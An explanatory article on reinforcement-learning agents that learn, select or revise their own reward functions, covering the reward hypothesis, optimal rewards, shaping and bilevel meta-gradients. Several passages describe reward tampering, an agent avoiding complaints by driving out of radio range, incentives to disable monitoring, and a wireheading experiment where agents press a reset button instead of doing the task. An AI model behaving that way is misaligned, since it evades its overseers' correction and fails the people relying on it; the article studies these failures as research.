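# Agents that learn and revise their own reward functions, and what can be guaranteed about them

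## What does it mean for an agent to learn or change its own reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In most applications, an engineer writes the rule that assigns the reward, called the reward function, and this rule stays fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. In some designs, however, the agent or a second program overseeing it infers the rule from people's feedback, chooses it from several candidates, or rewrites it while the agent is running. One reason for these designs is that tasks outside games rarely come with a score, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

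### A delivery robot

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function, which gives a number to each move. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle those probabilities, and that the route by which the agent arrived adds nothing. Take a robot that starts each trip at a depot with one parcel:

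| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Wait | Stays at the depot | 0 |
| Depot | Cross the lawn | Reaches the customer (95%) or gets stuck (5%) | 10 or −20 |
| Depot | Take the road | Reaches the road | 0 |
| Road | Drive on | Reaches the customer | 10 |

The trip ends at the customer's door, or in the mud, where a person has to come and fetch the robot.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, such as "always take the road". To compare policies, we add up the rewards from a trip, giving later rewards less weight using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. This sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is called the discounted return, and a policy's value is its average discounted return over all possible chance outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction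 ends at the next step.

With γ = 0.9 and a rescue penalty of 20, the lawn is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. The road gives no reward on the first step and 10 on the second, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step and then taking the road is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Taking the road immediately is therefore narrowly optimal. If the rescue penalty were less than 10, the lawn would be optimal instead, and with no penalty it would be worth 9.5.

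Textbook diagrams usually put the reward function in the environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, called that picture misleading for animals, whose reward signals arise inside the body. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) leaves open whether the function is part of the agent or its output arrives with each observation. When an agent changes "its own" reward function, access to the function matters more than its location. An agent's own reward function is the one its acting part is maximising, wherever the code is.

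### Three things called "the objective"

People use the word "objective" for at least three things. The inner reward is the function that the robot's acting part currently maximises. The outer criterion is the fixed measure by which somebody judges the resulting behaviour. For example, the firm could score every trip with the numbers in the table but give the robot different numbers to maximise. The third is what the firm actually wants: contented customers, unbroken crockery and lawns without ruts, most of which is missing from the table.

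Singh and colleagues separate the first two. In their set-up, a reward function drives the agent's learning during its lifetime, while a fitness function gives one score to the agent's whole history in its environment. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) makes the same distinction, between an objective reward function that evaluates behaviour and another that the designer builds in to guide it. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "task reward" for the function that evaluates behaviour.

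*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concerns a wider gap, between the designer's preferences, represented by a function r\*, and the proxy that the agent optimises because those preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In practice there is usually an outer criterion between the two, as in the robot example, where the firm cannot measure contentment on each trip and counts rescues instead. Things can therefore go wrong in two places. The inner reward may produce behaviour that scores badly on the outer criterion, which is a problem a theorem can address. The outer criterion may also miss what the firm wants, and then a theorem that ties behaviour to the criterion gives little assurance that the firm will get it.

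### Can a reward function hold a goal at all?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out when this is true. It treats a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. It counts one policy as better than another if, from some point in time onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable. A reward function that looks only at the latest step can then represent the goal if and only if the ordering meets five axioms. Four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for expected utility. The ordering must compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as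 high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into two others must not flip the preference between them (independence). Any lottery ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some mixture of those two (continuity). The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is new. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference in their utility by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. The utility of a history then equals the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Without the fifth axiom, a reward function still exists, but it may need a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent (one with limited memory or computing power) may not have.

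Some ordinary goals break these axioms. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day, and the firm wants as much delivery reward as possible with an average of at most one rescue per hundred days. Taking the road every day meets the limit, but taking the lawn every day causes five rescues per hundred days, so the firm prefers the road. Now suppose that under either plan the robot stays in the depot four days out of five. Taking the lawn on the remaining days causes only one rescue per hundred days, which the firm allows, and earns more delivery reward than the road (9.5 a trip against 9). The firm now prefers the lawn, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues prove the general point using constrained Markov decision processes, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping others within limits. This is one reason to state a safety limit separately instead of relying on a penalty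 inside the reward.

Other failures depend on what counts as a state. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that in any finite environment of this kind, some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any such one-step reward function. A firm has such a goal if it would accept "lawn out, road back" or "road out, lawn back", but never the same route both ways. A reward function can express this goal if the state also records the outward route. Goals whose parts can't be compared are harder to handle. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the hypothesis rules them out in advance. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives, which often act as minimum requirements, violate independence and continuity much as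 the firm's rescue limit does.

### Learning, selecting and revising

An agent can come by a new reward function in three ways.

An agent can learn its reward function from evidence. Suppose the robot's builders do not know whether a rescue costs the firm nothing or 20, and consider the two equally likely. The expected penalty is 10, and the lawn and the road tie. Then the robot gets stuck and the dispatcher complains. If a complaint is four times as likely when rescues cost 20 as when they cost nothing, the odds move to four to one in favor of 20. The expected penalty rises to 16, the lawn's value drops to 8.7, and the road becomes the better choice. The robot's belief about what the firm cares about can be right or wrong, because there is a fact of the matter. Leike and colleagues base their whole proposal on this kind of learning. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to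 achieve, and at the same time a reinforcement learner learns how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and do not claim to have shown it.

Selecting a reward from a list is a different task, because the outer criterion is already known and the only question is which inner reward leads to good scores on it. The robot might have three candidate rewards. The first gives 10 at the customer's door and nothing else. The second is the firm's table. The third gives 10 at the door and 2 for reaching the road. A fully trained robot crosses the lawn under the first and scores 8.5 by the firm's measure. Under the second and third it takes the road and scores 9, so the third does as well as the firm's own numbers even though it has no penalty for a rescue. ORSO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, automates this kind of comparison.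 It keeps one policy per candidate, chooses one in each round for more training, evaluates it under the task reward, and returns the best at the end. Dividing a limited training budget among the candidates is difficult because one that looks good early may stop improving.

Revising means changing a reward that the agent is already using. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes a method that does this during the agent's lifetime, adjusting the reward in small steps in the direction that raises the designer's own reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) contains a simpler illustration, in which the learner picks at random among the actions with the highest immediate reward. In each round the designer looks at the current policy, penalises the worst action still in use and rewards the others, and the learner drops the penalised one. At the depot, the learner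 would drop waiting (8.1) first and the lawn (8.5) second, which leaves the road. Unlike selection, revision affects a learner that already has habits from the old reward. A robot that plans far enough ahead may also find that its current reward is easier to maximise if the revision never happens.

Actual systems mix these activities. For example, a reward model that keeps learning from a user while the agent trains is also revising the reward the agent is already using.

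### Two levels, and something that stays fixed

Most of these designs have the same shape. When researchers write it as one optimisation problem nested inside another, they call it bilevel optimisation. For the robot it looks like this:

- Outer criterion (stays fixed): the firm's score for each trip
- ↓ Upper level (sets the inner reward): learns, selects or revises the reward function in the light of those scores
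- ↓ Lower level (acts on the inner reward): learns a policy for the current reward function
- ↓ Environment: depot, road, lawn and mud turn the policy into actual trips
- ↺ The outer criterion scores the trips, and the upper level goes round again

The upper level may be an engineer, a search algorithm or, in the evolutionary framing of Singh and colleagues, natural selection. If it runs on the same machine as the lower level, the agent literally changes its own reward function.

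Without the top line, the word "improvement" loses its meaning. A robot might be free to edit its inner reward and score itself by whatever reward it currently has. With the original table, it takes the road and earns 9. If it deletes the rescue penalty, it switches to the lawn and raises its own score to 9.5, although its score by the firm's measure falls from 9 to 8.5. Multiplying every number in the original table by a hundred would raise its own score to 900 without changing any of its actions. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues shows this formally, since it fixes the reward function only up to a positive scale factor. Scores under the old and new rewards therefore can't be compared, and any claim that a revision helped needs a criterion that the revision didn't change.

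The firm may also revise the outer criterion, for example by counting ruts. But any claim that the new criterion is better then relies on some other standard that hasn't changed, even if that is only the firm's judgement. In reward modelling, that standard is the user's intentions, which nobody can observe directly, so improvement is harder to check than in ORSO, where the program evaluates each policy under a known task reward.

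### What a theorem can promise

Theorems about such agents promise quite different things, and a design can have one guarantee without the others.

Singh and colleagues' agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning provably converges to the best policy for its reward function, so the robot would eventually prefer the road. The theorem doesn't cover how often the robot gets stuck before then, and it assumes that the reward function doesn't change.

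Regret bounds limit how much an agent loses while it learns. Each lawn crossing loses an expected 0.5 by the firm's measure. If a theorem caps the total shortfall after K trips at 5√K, the robot loses at most 50 over the first 100 trips and 500 over the first 10,000, so the limit on its average loss falls from 0.5 a trip to 0.05. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) states the general aim, which is regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. When rewards can change, the bound has to specify which reward the regret is measured against. A robot whose inner reward lacks the rescue penalty can cross the lawn every day with no regret under that reward, while losing an expected 0.5 a trip under the outer criterion for as long as it runs.

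A constraint may have to hold with certainty or only with some probability. If the robot must never get stuck, it can't cross the lawn even once to see what happens, so somebody has to tell it about the mud beforehand. If it must stay out of the mud with probability at least 0.9 over its whole working life, it can cross twice, since 0.95² is just over 0.90, but not three times.

Another kind of guarantee is that changing the reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) starts from the fact that many reward functions induce the same optimal behaviour, but some make learning faster. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 9 for reaching the road and nothing at the door if it came that way. The road is still worth 9 and the lawn 8.5, so the road remains optimal, but the robot gets the reward one step sooner. If the original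 reward made the wrong behaviour optimal, the new one does too.

The last kind concerns interference. Suppose complaints reach the robot by radio, and a complaint restores a missing rescue penalty. If each trip is scored by the reward function in force at the time, the robot expects 9.5 points a trip until a complaint gets through and 9 afterwards, so it gains half a point a trip by driving out of radio range. That would be a small case of reward tampering, which means changing the reward function or its inputs instead of doing what the function was meant to reward. Leike and colleagues identify a related danger, in which an agent has an incentive to disable the systems that monitor it. Under a guarantee against such incentives, the robot could not raise its expected return by blocking, provoking or faking complaints. It might still lose the signal by accident or deliver parcels badly.

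## When does an agent do better with a reward other than the one it is judged by?

Designers usually give an agent the same reward function they will judge it by. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that this is often a poor choice, because an agent with limited foresight, memory or training time may score higher on that function when it is given a different one to pursue.

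### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the choice of an inner reward as an optimisation problem in 2009, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. Fix an agent A, with its learning algorithm and all its limits. Fix also a set 𝓡 of reward functions that it could use, and a probability distribution P over the environments it may meet. The problem is then:

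choose r in 𝓡 to maximise E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here h is the whole history that A produces while it learns from r in the environment M, and F is the outer criterion.

The set 𝓡 has to include the reward that restates F, so the best reward in 𝓡 can't do worse than that one. Whether it does better depends on the agent. Suppose an unbounded agent always finds, among all possible rules for turning histories into actions, the one with the highest expected reward. With F as its reward, it finds the rule with the highest expected F, so no other reward can lead it to a better rule. Sorg and colleagues offer that result as a conjecture, though it follows almost immediately from this definition of "unbounded".

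A bounded agent ends up with a policy other than the best one, and which policy it finds depends on the reward it is given. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* lists computation, representation and the availability of data among the limits that all practical agents have. A well-chosen inner reward can guide the agent's flawed search towards a better result, even though that reward would be an odd goal in itself.

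### A planner that looks two steps ahead

An agent starts at square 0 of a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10. There it can open a hatch, which gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the run, or it can walk. Reaching square 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and no other move gives any reward. With γ = 0.9, the reward at square 10 is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the start, so walking is the right decision.

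The agent plans in the way that Sorg and colleagues' agents do. It estimates the value of an action with d steps of lookahead as

Q_d(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0,

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. It takes the action with the highest estimate, and plans again from the next square. With two steps of lookahead the hatch is worth 0.1 and walking is worth 0, because nothing within two steps of the start pays except the hatch. The agent opens the hatch.

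If the inner reward is increased by 0.06 for every step forward, two steps forward are worth 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.114. This is more than the hatch is worth, so the agent walks all the way to the end. The outer criterion excludes the bonus, so the run still scores 0.39.

A bigger bonus also works for this agent, but not for a slightly better one. With 0.3 per step forward, an agent at square 9 can finish for 1.3. If it looks three steps ahead, it also sees that it could step back, step forward again and then finish, for 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 1.3 = 1.323. So it steps back. When it returns to square 9 it makes the same calculation, and it never finishes. The outer scores are:

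| Inner reward | Two-step lookahead | Three-step lookahead | Unlimited lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer criterion's own reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Plus 0.06 per step forward | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Plus 0.3 per step forward | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

The right inner reward therefore depends on both the agent and its environment. Upgrading the planner without changing the reward can make performance collapse.

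### Foraging for a worm

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial bird in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The outer criterion is the average number of worms eaten per step.

In one version the bird always sees the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and some positions need eight. Sorg and colleagues searched a small family of inner rewards for the best one at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird moves at random whatever its reward, so no reward could help. At depth 8 and above, the outer criterion's own reward was already optimal. At depths from 1 to 7, the chosen reward helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead.

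In another version, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when standing on it. It also wrongly treats its current observation as the complete state, ignoring that a corridor it just found empty is still empty. Its learned model keeps predicting food where it has eaten before, and the bird gets stuck.

The candidate inner rewards had two parts. One paid for eating. The other paid 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place, so that neglected actions paid more. The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and neglected actions a weight of 0.989. Sorg and colleagues ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged over 200 trials:

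| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best inner reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird with the best inner reward still had the wrong model. It did well because the reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor, roughly as a bird with a correct model would. It scored 65% as much as the bird that remembers which corridors it has checked, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

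Sorg and colleagues designed these grids to expose particular weaknesses, and a reward tuned by simulation in one environment may fit only that environment. They checked these concerns in two ways. First, they tuned a reward for a grid with a dark room, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and tried it in a grid where a fan blew the bird off course. The bird got 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned to the fan and 0.0335 with the outer criterion's own reward. Second, they used a standard textbook problem, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line. Adding the height of the tip to the inner reward sped up learning at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

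A different reward can also help when an agent's life is short. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that live for 20,000 steps in a grid with two closed boxes, which contain no food for the first 10,000 steps. During that time, a reward tied only to eating gives an agent nothing to learn from. The best reward they found, after searching through 54,000 candidates, penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 per step but by only 0.01 when a box was half open, which happens just after the agent opens it. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, so they had already learned to do it when the food appeared.

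### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

A search on that scale is practical only when the reward has a few adjustable numbers. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* replaced the search with repeated small changes to those numbers, each in the direction expected to improve the agent's performance. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used the same idea in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* to train a neural network as the reward function. Their network was recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory of its inputs, and it produced a reward at each step based on the agent's entire lifetime so far.

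Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from the network's rewards. The outer criterion was the task reward the agent collected over its lifetime, typically hundreds of attempts. Zheng and colleagues then adjusted the network by differentiating through the agent's learning (a meta-gradient) and started a new agent on a new task from the same family, carrying over only the reward function.

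In one family of tasks, a hidden goal stayed in the same place throughout an agent's lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The trained network rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for returning to it, although no one had programmed a novelty bonus. A standard novelty bonus also got agents to explore, but it kept rewarding exploration after they had found the goal.

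In another family, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. Shortly before each swap, the network began to give negative rewards for the agent's current habit. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted faster when the swap came. The inner reward briefly punished behaviour that the outer criterion still rewarded, and the agent's lifetime score rose.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the learned rewards to agents unlike those they had trained them on. Some had their left and right controls swapped, as well as up and down. Others could move diagonally, or learned by Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. The rewards still helped because they depended on where the agent went rather than which action it took. Policies transferred directly did poorly with reversed controls. With unchanged controls, however, the learned rewards did worse than RL², a method that carries a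 trained policy network over to each new task, because agents using the learned rewards started from a random policy and had to learn everything again.

Zheng and colleagues call these experiments, which used small grid worlds, proofs of concept. They showed that a reward function can store knowledge about a family of tasks, but did not claim that it is the best place to store that knowledge.

### Changes that leave the optimum alone

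In the corridor, the bonus of 0.3 made pacing back and forth better than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998 while training a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add guidance without this risk. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out their theorem in a lecture. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the shaping term

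F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Every policy that is optimal with the shaping term is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping terms over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the γᵀΦ(s_T) term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies and not only which one is best. A cyclist gains nothing by circling, because each loop ends at the same potential where it began.

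When runs end, shaping can change the optimum, because γᵀΦ(s_T) may depend on how and when the agent finishes. Suppose the state behind the corridor's hatch has a potential of 0.5 and all other states have 0. Opening the hatch now yields 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is more than the 0.39 for walking, so the optimum changes. Giving every terminal state a potential of zero prevents this. When there is no discounting (γ = 1), Klassen also lists the condition that every policy must eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and which gives no further reward.

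Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that for any added term that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some original reward for which the addition makes the wrong policies optimal. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* explain that this assumes the transition probabilities can be anything. In a particular environment, other additions may be harmless. For example, the 0.06 bonus in the corridor is not a difference of potentials, but walking to the end remains optimal with it. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't be sure that such an addition is harmless.

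A good potential can help a bounded agent a great deal. Klassen notes that the optimal value of each state would be an ideal choice. In the corridor, this makes Φ rise from 0.39 at square 0 to 1 at square 9. Each step forward then gives a reward of 0, opening the hatch gives 0.1 − 0.39 = −0.29, and stepping back also gives a negative reward, so an agent that looks only one step ahead walks to the end. A designer who knew the optimal values would have little need for the agent to learn, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate of them, such as the negative of the distance to the goal.

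Shaping would not have helped the bird that couldn't see the worm. The bird already plans optimally in its model of the world, but the model is wrong. The theorem applies to that model just as it does to the real grid, so adding a potential leaves the bird's actions unchanged, including its mistakes. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that such an agent needs a reward that changes which actions are optimal.

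They also argue that the effect of shaping wears off. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Experience gradually overwrites those initial estimates. The argument doesn't apply to a planner that starts from zero at every step, like the one in the corridor, so the help it gets from Φ doesn't wear off.

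### An unchanged optimum does not protect a learner

The shaping theorem compares finished policies. It contains nothing about whether a given learning algorithm will reach a good one, and recent experiments show how wide that gap can be. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with a homeostatic reward, which pays an agent for bringing internal needs back down, much as eating relieves hunger. The agents had three needs, which grew a little at each step. Seeing a new view relieved one, picking up an object relieved another, and opening a door relieved the third. Each need h ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The total drive D was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent received

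r_t = D_t − D_{t+1},

in addition to the ordinary reward for completing the task.

Metoyer then changed an action that normally did nothing so that, for some agents, it reset all three needs to zero. Agents that took this action were rewarded for the relief. This is a small case of wireheading, a kind of reward tampering in which an agent directly controls its own reward signal.

One might expect little harm from it, because no agent can collect more than 0.75 of relief in an episode. The proof is another telescoping sum. For an episode of T steps the discounted total is

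D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T.

Drives are never negative, so both subtracted parts are at least zero and the total is at most D₀ = 0.75. A reset only sets the next drive to zero, which is a permitted value, so this limit applies no matter how often the agent presses.

The reward is almost a shaping term. With the potential Φ = −D, exact shaping would give D_t − γD_{t+1}. Metoyer's reward is D_t − D_{t+1}, which is lower by (1 − γ)D_{t+1}. At the γ of 0.99 used in training, the difference is 1% of the remaining drive at each step, and never more than 0.03. Exact shaping would also set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, whereas Metoyer's reward penalizes the agent for any drive left over. With both corrections, every policy would receive exactly 0.75, with or without the reset. Otherwise, a policy that keeps its needs low has a slight advantage. Metoyer calculated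 that on a simplified grid the best policy presses once or twice, gains 0.012 or 0.048 by doing so, depending on how fast needs grow, and still completes the task.

Metoyer checked the real tasks by sampling 200 layouts of each and calculating the total reward that successful runs would earn. An episode that fails the task earns at most 0.75. On every sampled layout, at every growth rate used in training, at least one successful run earned more than that. Where the agent could reset its needs, the best successful runs earned at least 1.46. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, and they assume an agent that sees the whole layout, while the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. Still, they make it hard to attribute the results to a reward that favoured giving up.

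The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. PPO learned to do this in 71 of 80 training runs (20 random seeds in each of four settings) without the reset action, and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, a similar task with a ball behind a locked door, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it.

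The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they were not quite addicted to the reset button. In two of the four DoorKey settings, they pressed it less often than a uniformly random agent. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door. When Metoyer replayed their final policies, the policies collected 93–96% of the maximum possible relief and almost no reward from the task.

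Metoyer's explanation is that a nearly random agent with this action takes it about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the available relief. Because the agent gets relief constantly but almost never gets the task reward, training does little to steer it towards the task. The training logs are consistent with this, since all but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal by chance at some point, but few improved afterwards. However, no experiment has tested the explanation directly. Metoyer used essentially one configuration of PPO, and a different setting for how strongly it favours random behaviour might have changed the outcome.

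The same inner reward helped considerably before the reset action was added. In one DoorKey setting, PPO solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone and in all 20 with the homeostatic reward added. Once the reset action was available, PPO with both rewards solved it in only 1 of 20 runs.

Charging for each press reversed the damage:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Median share of steps spent pressing |
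|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. This threshold lies between the penalty that failed and the lowest one that worked, a range Metoyer did not test. The true threshold may be higher because the simplified grid leaves out the need for new views. Learning with a penalty of 0.1 was slower than learning without the reset action. A designer can also penalize a press only if the system can detect it.

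Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One was a formula for when agents would "farm" relief by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key. Another was that this farming would carry over to KeyCorridor, but there it appeared early in training and then disappeared. A third was that, with a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, agents would keep pressing and only about 3 runs in 20 would solve the task.

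## How do two-level designs learn or select a reward function?

Metoyer's agents failed with a reward whose optimum was sound, so it isn't enough for an upper level to check what the best policy for a reward would be. It has to judge a reward by what the lower level does with it. As an optimisation problem, this is:

choose φ to maximise J(θ(φ)), where θ(φ) = Alg(r_φ)

Here φ (phi) stands for the adjustable numbers in the inner reward r_φ, Alg for the lower level's learning algorithm, θ(φ) (theta) for the policy parameters it produces, and J for the outer criterion. This is the optimal reward problem again, with the search now over φ. The upper level can improve φ in small steps if φ can vary continuously, but it needs a different method to choose from a finite list.

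In some designs, a teacher sets the rewards at the upper level. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts with an expert who already knows the optimal policy and sets rewards that help the agent find it sooner. It ends with an agent that designs its own rewards as it learns. The methods below are for the second case, where nobody knows the optimal policy.

### A target set too high on purpose

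Suppose a robot's whole policy is one number, its cruising speed θ, and the firm wants a speed of 1 metre per second. The upper level sets a target φ, and the inner reward is −(θ − φ)². Like many learning algorithms, the robot's also penalises large parameters, here by 0.25θ². The lower level therefore minimises

(θ − φ)² + 0.25θ².

The derivative, 2(θ − φ) + 0.5θ, is zero when θ = 0.8φ. If the upper level sets φ to the firm's true target, 1, the robot drives at 0.8. The best choice for this learner is φ = 1.25, which makes the robot drive at 1, even though 1.25 is not what the firm wants. If an engineer later removes the penalty on large parameters but keeps this reward, the robot will drive at 1.25.

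Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, worked out a similar case exactly. A model produces outputs that should resemble noisy data. Its reward is −u times the squared distance between its output and the data, and it maximises this reward plus λ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its outputs. If everything is Gaussian and one-dimensional, the optimal output variance is λ/(2u). The upper level maximises the probability that the model assigns to the real data, so the best variance is that of the data, σ². The best reward strength is therefore u = λ/(2σ²), which doubles if the entropy weight λ doubles.

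### Differentiating through the learner

In the speed example we could solve for θ(φ) by hand. With a neural network the upper level has to estimate which way to move φ, and the chain rule splits this into two factors:

dJ/dφ = dJ/dθ × dθ/dφ

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy to raise the outer criterion. The second is harder to compute because it measures how the trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly.

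Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, differentiate through one learning update. In the speed example, one update with step size α is

θ′ = θ − α(2.5θ − 2φ),

so dθ′/dφ = 2α, or 0.2 for α = 0.1. In general the update is θ′ = θ + αΔ(θ, φ), where Δ is the policy gradient under the inner reward, and dθ′/dφ = α ∂Δ/∂φ. A policy gradient multiplies the direction that makes each action more likely by the rewards that followed the action. To get ∂Δ/∂φ, the program replaces those rewards with their derivatives with respect to φ. The agent can then alternate, updating its policy once and its reward once.

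This meta-gradient takes little compute, but it accounts for only one update. If each robot starts from a speed of 0, one update takes it to 0.2φ, so an upper level that checks the speed after one update will settle on φ = 5. A robot that trains to the end with that reward drives at 4. Differentiating through ten updates gives φ ≈ 1.32 and a final speed of 1.06, which is much better, but the program has to keep all ten updates in memory. The error disappears in this example if the robot keeps its speed from one reward update to the next, because both levels stop changing only at φ = 1.25 and θ = 1. But a reward tuned on learners early in their training may not suit them later.

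The alternative is implicit differentiation, which uses only the final θ from training. At the lower level's optimum, 2.5θ − 2φ = 0. For this to stay true when φ changes slightly, 2.5 dθ/dφ − 2 must equal 0, so dθ/dφ = 0.8. At φ = 1, θ is also 0.8, so the slope of an outer loss of (θ − 1)² with respect to φ is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.32, and φ should go up. If the upper level raises φ by half the size of the slope at each step, φ goes from 1 to 1.16 to 1.218 and on towards 1.25.

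For a general policy, the same argument starts from Δ(θ(φ), φ) = 0 and gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A, where H = ∂Δ/∂θ and A = ∂Δ/∂φ.

The formula uses the inverse of H, which is hard to compute because H has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) approximates the inverse with a series. In the speed example, this means replacing 1/2.5 with 0.1 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …). Each term requires only the product of H with a vector, which standard software can compute without storing H, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The exact derivative here is 0.8. Ten terms give 0.755, the same as differentiating through ten updates, but without requiring a record of the training.

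Implicit differentiation assumes that the lower level has finished learning, so its formula is wrong for a policy that is still improving. It also requires H to have an inverse, which may not exist if several policies are equally good. Even when the formula is correct, the gradient can be zero although a better reward exists. The delivery robot, for example, changes its route only when the rescue penalty in its inner reward passes 10. An upper level that starts with a penalty of 5 computes a gradient of zero, although a penalty of 11 would earn the firm another half point a trip.

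Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by merging the two levels into one loss, the outer loss plus λ times the amount by which the lower level falls short of its own optimum. At φ = 1 in the speed example, the slope of this merged loss is −0.178 for λ = 1, −0.296 for λ = 10 and −0.317 for λ = 100, compared with the true −0.32. In general, according to *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), λ must grow in proportion to 1/ε to achieve a gradient error of order ε. The merged loss does not become less smooth as λ grows, so a large λ does not by itself force the upper level to take smaller steps. This result assumes that the lower level has a single bowl-shaped minimum, much like the one in the speed example.

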